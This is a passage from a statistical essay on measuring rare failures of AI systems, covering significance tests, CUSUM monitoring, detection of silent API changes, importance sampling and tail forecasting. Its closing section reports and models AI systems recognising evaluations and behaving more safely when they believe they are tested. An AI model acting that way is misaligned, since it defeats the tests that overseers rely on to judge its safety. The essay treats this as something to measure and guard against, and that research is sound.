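| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 |

Fisher's test is slightly conservative with counts like these, so it needs closer to 25,500 trials to detect a doubling from 0.1%. Detecting a doubling takes about 24 expected failures from the safer version, however many trials that requires. A halving is harder to detect than a doubling from the same starting rate, because the safer version then produces fewer failures.

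### Running both versions on the same prompts

A tester can sometimes use fewer trials by giving both versions the same prompts. *McNemar's test*, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the prompts whose outcomes differed between the versions. If the versions are equally safe, each of these prompts is as likely to have gone from pass to failure as from failure to pass, so the test is the same as checking whether a coin is fair.

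Suppose the old version fails on two of 1,000 prompts and the new version on ten, with one trial of each prompt per version. If the new version's ten failures include both of the old ones, the result changed on eight prompts, always from success to failure, and the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.008. If the two sets of failures don't overlap, ten prompts changed from success to failure and two from failure to success, and the p-value is 0.04. Fisher's test also gives 0.04.

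Pairing therefore helps only when the same prompts fail under both versions. For rare failures, it reduces the number of trials needed by a proportion equal to the positive agreement between the two versions. With a positive agreement of 0.5, detecting the doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 12,000 prompts instead of 23,500. If the old version had no failures, pairing does not reduce the number of trials, because no prompt failed under both versions.

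Pairing helps more when failures are common. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used a one-sided McNemar's test to check whether methods of running models with fewer computing resources make them less accurate. In their example, a model is right about half the time on a benchmark and 10% of the answers change. Treating the two scores as independent would then overstate the standard error of the difference by a factor of about 2.2. In one case, they compressed some of the numbers that Llama 3.1 8B stores while it works. Its accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points, and the paired test gave a p-value of about 0.00002.

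Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing prompts whose outcome is unlikely to change, since running them adds work without affecting the test. This let them cut one benchmark by almost half. Removing such prompts would be risky when testing for rare failures, because a new version may fail on a prompt that the old one always passed. If the old version has no recorded failures, there are none to use in choosing which prompts to keep.

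McNemar's test also assumes that each prompt contributes one independent comparison. Suppose a tester runs 100 prompts ten times per version, the old version never fails, and the new version fails six times, always on the same prompt. Counting the six failures separately gives a p-value of 0.03 for the whole set, even though only one prompt changed. Fisher's test on that prompt alone compares zero failures in ten runs with six in ten and gives a p-value of 0.01, so the new version probably fails more often on that prompt. It is much less clear whether it also fails more often on similar prompts. To test that, the tester should treat each prompt's change in failure rate as one observation.

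### When "no significant change" means very little

A non-significant result may mean that nothing changed or that the test was too small to detect a change. *PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested models that received a description of the user's current state, such as how focused the user was. The study comes from a company that develops such descriptions. When the models were also told how to adapt to that state, they failed a safety check in six of 72 cases, compared with one of 72 in the comparison group. The difference isn't significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.12). But its 95% interval runs from 0.6 percentage points fewer failures to 15.7 points more, so the data are compatible with a serious increase. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues reasonably flag the imbalance for follow-up.

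To show that a new version is acceptable, the tester first sets a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest increase in failure rate that would still be acceptable. The new version passes if the whole interval for the increase lies below this margin. An *equivalence test* also requires the interval to exclude a large decrease. In the *PresenceBench* case, the interval extends to 15.7 points, so a margin of five points would leave non-inferiority unproven.

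The following cases use a margin of 0.1 percentage points, which would let a rate of 0.1% double.

| Old version | New version | Fisher's p | 95% interval for the change, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | −0.47 to +0.47 | Too little data |
| 20 in 20,000 | 20 in 20,000 | 1 | −0.065 to +0.065 | No important change |
| 0 in 1,000 | 6 in 1,000 | 0.03 | +0.1 to +1.3 | Worse, by an uncertain amount |
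| 1,000 in a million | 1,200 in a million | Below 0.001 | +0.01 to +0.03 | Worse, but within the margin |

The first two rows have the same failure rates and p-values, but only the second is evidence of stability. If both versions fail 0.1% of the time, the tester needs about 15,700 trials of each for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority, and about 21,000 for equivalence. Two rounds of 4,000 trials each, with no failures in either, would also meet this margin, because neither rate would then be likely to exceed 0.1%. They would still not limit how many times higher one rate could be than the other.

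The choice of margin can decide the result, so the tester should fix it in advance, based on the harm that extra failures would do. A margin of one percentage point may be harmless for a system that fails 10% of the time, but it would let a failure rate of 0.1% rise to 1.1%, eleven times as high. On a service that handles a million tasks a day, a margin of 0.1 points would allow a thousand more failures daily.

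### Watching for a change as it happens

When a developer monitors a system in use, failures arrive one at a time, and there are no two fixed rounds to compare. The developer wants to know as soon as failures become more frequent. Factories tracking rare defects and hospitals tracking rare complications have the same problem, and they often plot the number of trials between failures.

At a failure rate of 0.1%, the gap between failures averages 1,000 trials but varies a lot, and half of all gaps are shorter than 693. An alarm set for gaps of five trials or fewer would go off by mistake after one failure in 200, or about once in 200,000 trials. If the failure rate rose to 1%, the alarm would take about 2,000 trials on average to go off. If the rate only doubled, it would take about 50,000. A very long gap can signal an improvement, but it would have to exceed 5,300 trials to be as unusual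 as a gap of five or fewer.

A single gap ignores all the earlier ones. The *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, keeps a running score instead:

new score = max(0, old score + w)

When the tester is looking for a rise in the failure rate from p₀ to p₁, the step w is ln(p₁/p₀) after a failure and ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] after a pass. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, a failure adds 0.693 and a pass subtracts 0.001. Dividing the score by 0.693 makes it easier to read, because each failure then adds one point and about 690 passes remove one. The score can't go below zero, so a long run of passes doesn't hide a later rise in the failure rate.

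Suppose the alarm sounds when the score exceeds five. Six failures within 690 trials would trigger it, and so would ten spread over 3,000. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes the chart slower to detect a change. The next table gives approximate averages, assuming the score is zero when the change happens.

| Threshold, in failures | Trials until a false alarm at 0.1% | Delay after a rise to 0.2% | Delay after a rise to 1% |
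|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22,000 | 3,700 | 400 |
| 5 | 117,000 | 7,100 | 620 |
| 7 | 510,000 | 10,700 | 850 |

Raising the threshold from three to seven makes false alarms about 23 times rarer but roughly triples the delay in detecting a doubling of the failure rate. This seems worthwhile unless failures are very harmful.

To compare two kinds of chart fairly, a tester should set them to give false alarms equally often, as *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) does with detectors of invented text. The gap chart above gives one false alarm per 200,000 trials. A cumulative-sum chart set to the same rate would detect the doubling in roughly 8,000 trials instead of 50,000.

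*KAISEN* (2026) shows the same trade-off in models that predict disease risk. In 48 monitoring runs with a simulated shift, doubling the threshold cut the number of runs with a false alarm from 11 to three. It also reduced the number of shifts detected from 41 to 38 and raised the average delay for detected shifts from 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring periods. Small changes take longer to detect. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses a cumulative-sum chart to detect when a company hosting AI models starts to serve worse answers. It reports that the delay is inversely proportional to the square of the change, so a drop half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

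A standard rule for choosing the threshold sets it higher than necessary when failures are rare. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses these charts to decide when a model has reasoned for long enough, states that a threshold of ln γ guarantees at least γ steps, on average, before a false alarm. For 100,000 trials, the threshold would be 11.5, or about 17 failures. The guarantee holds, but the table shows that a threshold of five failures is enough. With the higher threshold, the chart would need about 28,000 trials to detect a doubling of the failure rate.

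The chart is faster than comparing two rounds partly because it assumes the normal failure rate is known. If a tester sets it up for a rate of 0.1% but the normal rate is really 0.15%, a chart with a threshold of five gives a false alarm about every 17,000 trials instead of every 117,000. Estimating the normal rate to within 20% takes about 100 failures, or 100,000 trials at a rate of 0.1%. The calculations also assume that failures are independent. A burst of related failures, as in the AISI network tests, could set off the alarm even if the model has not changed.

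### Services that change without notice

A change in behaviour is more likely when the tester uses a service name instead of a fixed snapshot. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) followed four GPT models for the 18 months to December 2025. Each time, they used the same prompts and test set to ask for a material's band gap, a property that determines how well it conducts electricity. The largest deviation from a model's average error was 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a fine-tuned GPT model, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o.

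Venugopal and colleagues attribute the 43% to a change in the service on 20 November 2024. The smaller figures are harder to interpret because the largest deviation tends to grow as more dates are tested, and some of it is ordinary variation between runs. Running several complete evaluations on the same day would have measured that variation.

This record can show changes of 10% to 40% because every prediction has a measurable error. Trials give much less information about a failure that occurs once in a thousand. If its rate rose by 43%, from 0.1% to 0.143%, a tester would need about 103,000 trials on each date for an 80% chance of detecting the change, so normal test programmes could miss it for years.

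Checking whether the model itself has changed is much cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one word fragment, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely fragments. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over several requests on each of two dates and compares the averages. It then pools the requests and repeatedly splits them at random to see how large a difference chance would produce. On open models of up to eight billion parameters, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking a set of 100 algebra questions.

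Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Fireworks had about 2.2 changes per service per year and Chutes about 0.8. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by looking for prompts on which a tiny change in the model greatly alters its answers, and tests the method on 131 services.

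An alarm from either method doesn't show that the system has become less safe, since new hardware or software can also shift the probabilities. The absence of an alarm doesn't rule out every relevant change either. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which someone altered the standing instructions given to Grok on the social network X. A monitor that queried Grok directly would probably have missed them. Still, testers can use these checks to decide when to spend money on a large safety test. They can also use them to divide a long record, so that they don't pool trials from before and after a suspected change.

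### Improvements and deteriorations that cancel out

The average failure rate can stay the same while the failures move to other prompts. Clinical psychologists face a similar problem when a treatment helps some patients and harms others. They use the *reliable change index*, which divides a patient's change in score by the standard error of that change. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change.

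*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the index to test questions instead of patients. It compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, running each question ten times per model. Before the main analysis, it excluded 52% of the questions for the Llama pair and 67% for the Qwen pair because the models' answers to them were always right or always wrong.

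Among the 652 remaining questions for Qwen, the newer model did reliably better on 306 and reliably worse on 254. Its accuracy on the full set was only 2.8 percentage points higher, rising from 44.9% to 47.7%, so the average hid many of these changes. The Llama pair also showed changes in both directions, but the paper gives two different counts of the questions that changed, 426 and 591.

On some questions, the index can too easily count a chance difference as a reliable change. Cacioli estimates one standard error for all 2,000 questions, including the many whose answers never vary, so the estimate is too small for the others. In both pairs, a difference of two correct answers out of ten counts as reliable. If a model has a steady 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least that much about half the time. Most of the Qwen changes are too large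 to be explained by this kind of chance variation, since the median reliable change was 90 percentage points.

When failures are rare, the index flags chance differences as reliable changes. Suppose 1,000 prompts each fail 0.1% of the time under both versions, with ten runs per version. About 98% of the prompts would never fail and would be left out. Nearly all of the remaining 20 or so would fail only once across both versions. The failure rates have a reliability of zero, and the standard error of a change is about 1.4 percentage points. One failure in ten runs is a change of ten points, so the index is about 7. It would flag all 20 prompts as reliably changed, about half for the better and half for the worse, even though their underlying failure rates were the same under both versions.

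Single runs are a poor substitute for repeated runs. Cacioli's test with one run per question at temperature 0 missed 42% of the Llama questions that the index classed as changed. Of the questions it flagged as changed, 25% were unchanged according to the index. The paper's summary instead says that single runs falsely flagged 25% of unchanged questions, but that share is about 5% by the paper's own counts.

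#### Consistency scores near the limit

Testers can also check whether newer versions behave more consistently than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran 15 models, released over about two years, five times on each task. They found that accuracy rose much faster than their overall reliability score, which combines consistency with several other measures. They measured consistency with the (2p − 1)² score from the first section.

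A change in scoring can look like a change in the systems. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that an earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave zero to every task on which the five runs didn't all agree. An agent that succeeded four times out of five scored 0, but it scores 0.36 under the corrected formula. The team also closed several routes by which agents could look up the answers to one benchmark. Scores from the early draft and the final version might therefore differ even if the agent didn't change.

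Even the corrected score depends heavily on how often an agent succeeds. In the tracker, the least accurate agent succeeds 17% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent that succeeds 50% of the time has 0.55. Five runs tend to agree when nearly all of them fail or nearly all succeed.

If we count rare safety failures instead, the score barely changes when their frequency does. With five runs per task and the same small failure rate f on every task, its expected value is about 1 − 3.2f. Doubling the rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would lower the score only from 0.997 to 0.994. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model is trivially consistent, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. That is a fair defence for ordinary task success. But tested systems are already close to perfect at avoiding rare, severe failures, and a rising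 consistency score may show only that these failures became less frequent.

### Why the safest version gets worse on retesting

Developers rarely test only one model, and releasing the one with the best result can make it seem to deteriorate later. Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints (copies of a model from different stages of training), each of which fails 1% of the time, and tests each one in 200 trials. Each checkpoint has a 13% chance of showing no failures, so there is a 94% chance that at least one of the 20 will show none. The developer releases that checkpoint and repeats the test a month later. The second test has an 87% chance of finding at least one failure, and on average it will find two. The failure rate seems to have risen from 0% to 1%, although it was 1% all along.

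Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. It happens whenever someone selects units for an extreme result that was partly due to luck. The chosen checkpoint may still be better than the others. If the checkpoints' failure rates follow a beta distribution with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, a checkpoint with no failures in 200 trials has an expected failure rate of about 0.67%. That is below the average, but a retest will still look like a deterioration.

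Cacioli found such a pattern in the Llama comparison. Among the questions that the old version got right at most 20% of the time, 163 reliably improved and none got worse. Among those it got right at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. Some of this is inevitable, since a score near the bottom has little room to fall. Cacioli notes that regression to the mean can't easily explain why Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law.

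Rerunning only the prompts that failed can make a system seem better when it isn't. If a system fails at random on 1% of trials, a test of 1,000 prompts will produce about ten failures. If the developer then adjusts the system and reruns those ten prompts once each, there is about a 90% chance that all ten will pass even if the adjustment did nothing. The developer will then probably conclude that the problem is fixed. If each of those prompts had instead failed half the time, ten passes would be strong evidence of a repair, because an unrepaired system would produce them only about once in a thousand attempts.

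Running new trials solves both problems. After choosing a checkpoint, the developer should estimate its failure rate from new trials alone and use that estimate as the baseline for later comparisons. To check a repair, the developer can rerun the failed prompts on both the old and new versions, in random order and with the same grader. If the old version now passes them too, the new version's passes can't be attributed to the repair.

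## Can rare failures be made frequent enough to measure?

At a failure rate of 0.1%, 10,000 trials produce about ten failures, which is too few to reliably measure how often the same prompts fail again. Testers can get more information from the same number of trials by choosing prompts that fail more often, estimating how close each prompt comes to failing, or making the conditions harder. All three methods rely on assumptions that ordinary trials don't need.

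### Sampling dangerous prompts more often

Suppose 1% of user prompts contain conflicting instructions, and a system fails on 10% of these. On the other prompts it fails once in 100,000 trials, so its base rate is about 0.101%. With 10,000 ordinary trials, the standard error of the estimated base rate is 31% of the rate.

*Importance sampling* draws failure-prone prompts more often and gives their failures less weight to compensate. If P(x) is the probability of prompt x in ordinary use and Q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimate from N trials is

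estimated base rate = (1/N) × sum of f(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

where f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

Suppose the tester uses conflicting instructions in half of the 10,000 trials. A failure on one of these prompts gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, because the prompts are 50 times as common in the test as in ordinary use. A failure on any other prompt gets a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. The tester can expect about 500 failures on the conflicting prompts, which contribute 500 × 0.02/10,000, or 0.1%, to the estimate. The standard error drops from 31% to 6% of the base rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 260,000 trials to reach the same precision.

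The 500 failures also help measure recurrence. If the tester reruns each failed prompt once and about 50 fail again, the conflicting prompts are probably all about equally risky. If nearly all 500 fail again, a tenth of the conflicting prompts probably cause nearly all the failures.

The tester has to know how common each kind of prompt is in real use. If the tester assumes that conflicting instructions make up 1% of real prompts but they actually make up 2%, the true base rate is almost twice the estimate.

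#### Failures that the sampler misses

The weights can't correct for prompts that the test leaves out. Suppose another 0.1% of real prompts use a file format that the tester hasn't thought of, and the system always fails on them. The true base rate is then about 0.2%. A tester who samples only conflicting instructions will get an estimate of 0.1% with a small standard error, and running more trials will shrink that error without bringing the estimate closer to 0.2%.

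Including a few other prompts barely helps. If ten of the 10,000 trials use other prompts, the estimate is correct on average over many such tests, but wrong in nearly every single test. There is a 99% chance that none of the ten uses the unfamiliar format, which leaves the estimate at about 0.1%. If one of them does use it, its failure has a weight of 990 and adds almost ten percentage points to the estimate.

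Testers can limit this problem with *defensive sampling*, which reserves a fixed share of the trials for prompts drawn as they occur in ordinary use. If that share is 10%, no failure can have a weight above 10. The tester in this example would then run 1,000 ordinary trials and still have a 37% chance of missing the unfamiliar format.

### Learning where the failures are

The tester in this example knew in advance that conflicting instructions were dangerous. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) instead used a program to find the dangerous inputs. They turned nine school mathematics problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Each template had about 100,000 versions. Three fairly small models answered each version several times, and Kim and colleagues counted a failure when the majority answer was wrong.

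In some cases, a single value accounted for most of the failures. In a template about how many of a juggler's balls are blue, 82% of the failures by the open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a recipe problem, 86% of the failures by Qwen2.5-Math occurred when the water part of the sugar-to-water ratio was 1. The model often made up a conversion between cups and teaspoons. In a problem about harvesting fruit, one value accounted for 81% of the failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

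Kim and colleagues find such values with the *cross-entropy method*:

1. Draw problems at random, with every value of each parameter equally likely.
2. Keep the problems that the model gets wrong, and weight them as in importance sampling.
3. For each parameter, calculate the share of the weighted failures that has each value.
4. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards these shares.
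5. After ten rounds, mix in some ordinary sampling as a defence, and estimate the failure rate with importance weights.

The fraction 2/7 is one of 31 possible values in the juggling problem, so its probability starts at about 3%. If 2/7 accounts for 82% of the weighted failures in every round, its probability rises to 11% after one round and about 55% after ten.

In the best case, the method needed 1/156 as many runs as ordinary sampling to estimate the failure rate equally precisely. With 10% defensive sampling and the largest number of answers per vote for each model, the median reduction in runs across the 17 combinations of model and template was only 4.6-fold, and one combination showed no reduction.

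The 156-fold saving, which came from Gemini on the fruit problem, also depended on voting over 16 answers. With four answers per vote, the saving on the same problem was only 1.06-fold. Voting removes occasional mistakes and leaves recurring ones, which are easier to find. If a model gets a problem wrong 10% of the time, at least half of its 16 answers will be wrong in only about six votes out of 100,000. Counting failures this way makes sense in mathematics, where users can take the majority answer. But if an agent deletes a user's files in one run out of 16, the 15 successful runs don't undo the harm. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well without voting.

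The method also needs some failures to start from, because a round without failures leaves the sampling probabilities unchanged. Gpt-oss never failed on four of the templates and Gemini never failed on five, so the study had to exclude nine of its 27 combinations of model and template. Failures were rarest in these combinations, so a more efficient method would have been most useful there.

#### Prompts without a template

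Most safety prompts don't come from a template. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tests whether a prompt's wording and meaning can predict how risky it is. Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts five times each and used the results to rank the prompts that had not failed. They then ran every prompt 150 times to check the ranking.

The top tenth of the ranking contained 25% of the prompts that now failed for the first time for Qwen 2.5 7B, and 19% for Gemma 3n E4B. A random tenth would have contained about 10%, so the ranking is a reasonable guide to which prompts to sample more often. But a tester who ran only the top tenth would have missed at least three-quarters of these prompts.

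Some of the new failures may also be grading errors. About 3.8% of Gemma's previously clean prompts failed at least once in the 150 runs. A grader that wrongly flagged 0.026% of harmless responses at random would have produced the same percentage.

### Sampling unlikely answers

Importance sampling can also make harmful answers more likely while keeping the prompt fixed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made a model less safe by adjusting its internal activity. They sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model, divided by its probability under the altered one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

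The method requires access to the model's weights. The altered model must also be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. If the altered model rarely produces some kind of harmful answer, the estimate will usually be too low, as in the example with the unfamiliar file format.

Angell and colleagues also used their method to study rewording, by generating 25 new versions of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request, which asked how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Llama 3.1 8B would give a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 new ones. Taking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect, but the result shows that a clean record on one wording may be very weak evidence about another. The one-in-eight-million estimate is less certain than the 28%, because Angell and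 colleagues checked their method against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is far too few to confirm a probability that small.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Even when every trial passes, some prompts are more likely than others to produce a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these differences to forecast how dangerous the riskiest prompt in a much larger set would be. They asked models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each prompt, they usually calculated the probability p of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, using the model's probabilities for each word fragment instead of repeated sampling.

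They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share S that score above ψ is often close to a straight line:

ln S = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of p by the same factor.

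For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts typically has a failure propensity of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, so we expect it to shrink by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Number of prompts | Failure propensity of the riskiest prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
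| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Running each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly produce no failures. However, the forecast suggests that a service receiving a million different prompts would get some that produce failures fairly often.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Using 1,000 prompts instead of 100 reduced the average error from about 2.0 orders of magnitude to 1.3. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared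 with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

A smaller test used whole answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, with only 100 to 500 samples per prompt, the test couldn't measure very small probabilities.

#### Later tests

The method assumes that the line stays straight and that the test contains the same kinds of prompt as real use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested it on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

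Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to chance, to curvature in the line, and to rare kinds of prompt that the test leaves out. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A random test set of 44 prompts would contain none of these attacks 87% of the time, but a deployment set of 891 would contain at least one 94% of the time. A line fitted to the scores of the other prompts could not predict how dangerous the attacks are.

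Angell and colleagues report more encouraging results. They used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But this was a fairly easy test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and the random split would have put different wordings of the same request in both groups.

Exact probabilities could help measure consistency even if the forecasts are unreliable. Two measurements of the same snapshot would give nearly the same probability for each prompt, so measurement reliability would be close to 1 even if no failures were observed. A tester could then see which prompts had become riskier in a new version. This works only if the tester can specify the harmful output in advance and the service reveals its probabilities.

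### Harder conditions

A simpler approach is to make the task harder, for example by adding time pressure or removing a safeguard, until failures are common. This reverses the restriction of range that shrinks correlations. In the earlier example, a third of the prompts failed 0.3% of the time and the rest never failed, and 100 trials per prompt gave a reliability of 0.17. If harder conditions multiplied every propensity by 50, the same number of trials would give a reliability of 0.92.

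But a test can reliably measure the wrong tendency. In Kim and colleagues' results, for example, two models swap places when the number of answers per vote changes.

| Problem | Answers per vote | Qwen2.5-Math failure rate | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of fish | 4 | 0.15% | 0.27% |
| Length of fish | 16 | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| Fruit harvest | 4 | 0.44% | 0.87% |
| Fruit harvest | 16 | 0.31% | 0.10% |

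With four answers per vote, Gemini fails about twice as often as Qwen on both problems, but with 16, Qwen fails two to three times as often as Gemini. The differences are much too large to be due to chance. Gemini probably makes more occasional mistakes, which voting removes, while Qwen makes more mistakes that recur. The order stayed the same on the other two problems for which the study reports both models.

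#### Checking the ordering

Before relying on hard conditions, a developer should check whether systems that fail more often under them also fail more often under ordinary conditions. Suppose the developer has 20 model versions. It can rank them by their failure rates under hard conditions, split them into a better ten and a worse ten, and run 1,000 ordinary trials of each version. If the ranking is unrelated to ordinary failures, each of those failures is equally likely to come from either group.

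With 20 ordinary failures, a split of 15 to 5 is just significant, with a two-sided p-value of 0.04. As in the comparison of March and June, five failures would be too few even if they all came from one group. Checking the ranking therefore requires around 20 ordinary failures, but the developer turned to hard conditions because ordinary failures were so scarce. The failures also have to come from several versions, because 15 from a single version would reveal little about the order of the others.

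Correlating the two sets of failure rates doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose the versions' ordinary propensities have a base rate of 0.1% and the same relative spread as the prompts above, and the hard test has a reliability of 0.92. Even if the true propensities were perfectly correlated, the expected correlation between the measured rates would be only 0.39 with 100 ordinary trials per version, and 0.78 with 1,000.

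Collecting the ordinary failures once may still be worthwhile. The developer could then test later versions with only the hard test, which needs fewer trials, as long as the relationship between hard and ordinary failures stays the same.

### Graded scores

A grader can score how serious each response is instead of recording only pass or fail. In the hidden-score model behind the tetrachoric correlation, suppose the hidden scores from two runs of the same prompt correlate at 0.5, and the most serious 0.1% of runs count as failures. A grade that captured the hidden score would have a reliability of 0.5 after one run, compared with about 0.05 for a pass-or-fail result. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take four graded runs per prompt or about 70 pass-or-fail runs.

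However, a low average grade doesn't guarantee that severe failures are rare. Suppose system A's grades have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and system B's have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. If the grades follow a bell curve and a grade above 7 is a failure, A fails 0.003% of the time, while B, despite its better average, fails 0.6% of the time, or about 200 times as often.

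*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) uses graded scores to estimate the probability of extreme behaviour, such as excessively long answers. The method estimates this probability in steps. Suppose a tenth of answers exceed 1,000 words, a tenth of those exceed 3,000, and a tenth of those exceed 10,000. The probability of an answer exceeding 10,000 words is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

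After each step, the program slightly changes the prompts that passed the threshold and keeps the new prompts that also pass. It therefore never has to estimate a very small probability directly. Eshra and colleagues applied this method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 runs for an estimate.

Length suits this method because an answer can be slightly too long, far too long or anything in between. An agent that deletes a database may show no milder form of the behaviour first, which would leave the program with no intermediate behaviour to follow. Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts by turning random numbers into strings of word fragments. They warn that the resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

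### Do test results carry over to use?

All of these methods assume that a system is as likely to fail on a given prompt in a test as in real use. This may be false if the system can detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

Current models can often tell tests from real use when someone asks them to. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from both, and the leading models told them apart much better than chance. Given one transcript of each kind, the four open models would pick the test about 80% of the time. These results don't show how often a model notices a test without being asked. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned the possibility of a test in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. The model may have recognised the test in other transcripts without saying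 so.

The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that manipulating this awareness changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. Other studies found that models that mention a test often behave more safely, but *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that such remarks had little effect on the behaviour of reasoning models. The same paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Because the results vary this much, testers can't correct a measured failure rate by multiplying it by a standard factor.

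Suppose a model classifies 90% of test prompts and 5% of real prompts as tests. It never fails on prompts it classifies as tests, and it fails on 0.1% of the rest. Its failure rate is then 0.01% in tests and 0.095% in use, almost ten times as high.

Repeating the test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model would probably recognise the same prompts each time and the results would look very consistent. After 30,000 independent trials without a failure, the rule of three would suggest an upper bound of 0.01% on the failure rate. But the model could have failed only in the roughly 3,000 trials it didn't recognise as tests, so the bound for unrecognised prompts is 0.1%. Discarding every transcript in which the model mentions a test wouldn't remove the trials in which it recognised the test without saying so.

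Trying to make failures more frequent may worsen this problem, since a set of unusually dangerous prompts probably looks more like a test than ordinary conversation does. Importance weights correct for how often a prompt appears, but they can't correct for a change in how the model responds to it. Realistic conversations should be harder to recognise as tests, but failures in them remain rare. Eshra and colleagues point out that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates failure rates in such conversations, loses precision when failures are very rare.

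*The Evaluation Differential* recommends narrowing safety claims when a model is known to behave differently in tests and in use. A developer will seldom know whether rare failures differ in this way, because comparing their rates requires enough failures in both settings. The developer can instead compare more frequent behaviours, such as an agent asking for permission before changing a file. A large difference would be a warning sign. Even if there is no difference, the rare failures could still depend on whether the model thinks it is being tested.

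## How should repeated trials be divided among prompts, runs and dates?

A tester with 10,000 runs available could run 10,000 prompts once each, run 500 prompts 20 times, or spread a smaller set over several dates and model versions. The best division depends on what the tester wants to measure. Running each prompt once gives the most precise average failure rate but can't show whether a failure recurs on the same prompt. A tester who runs a few prompts many times can see recurrence on those prompts but may miss most of the dangerous ones.

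### The average failure rate

If a tester runs N prompts m times each, the variance of the estimated base rate is

variance = μ(1 − μ) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (Nm)
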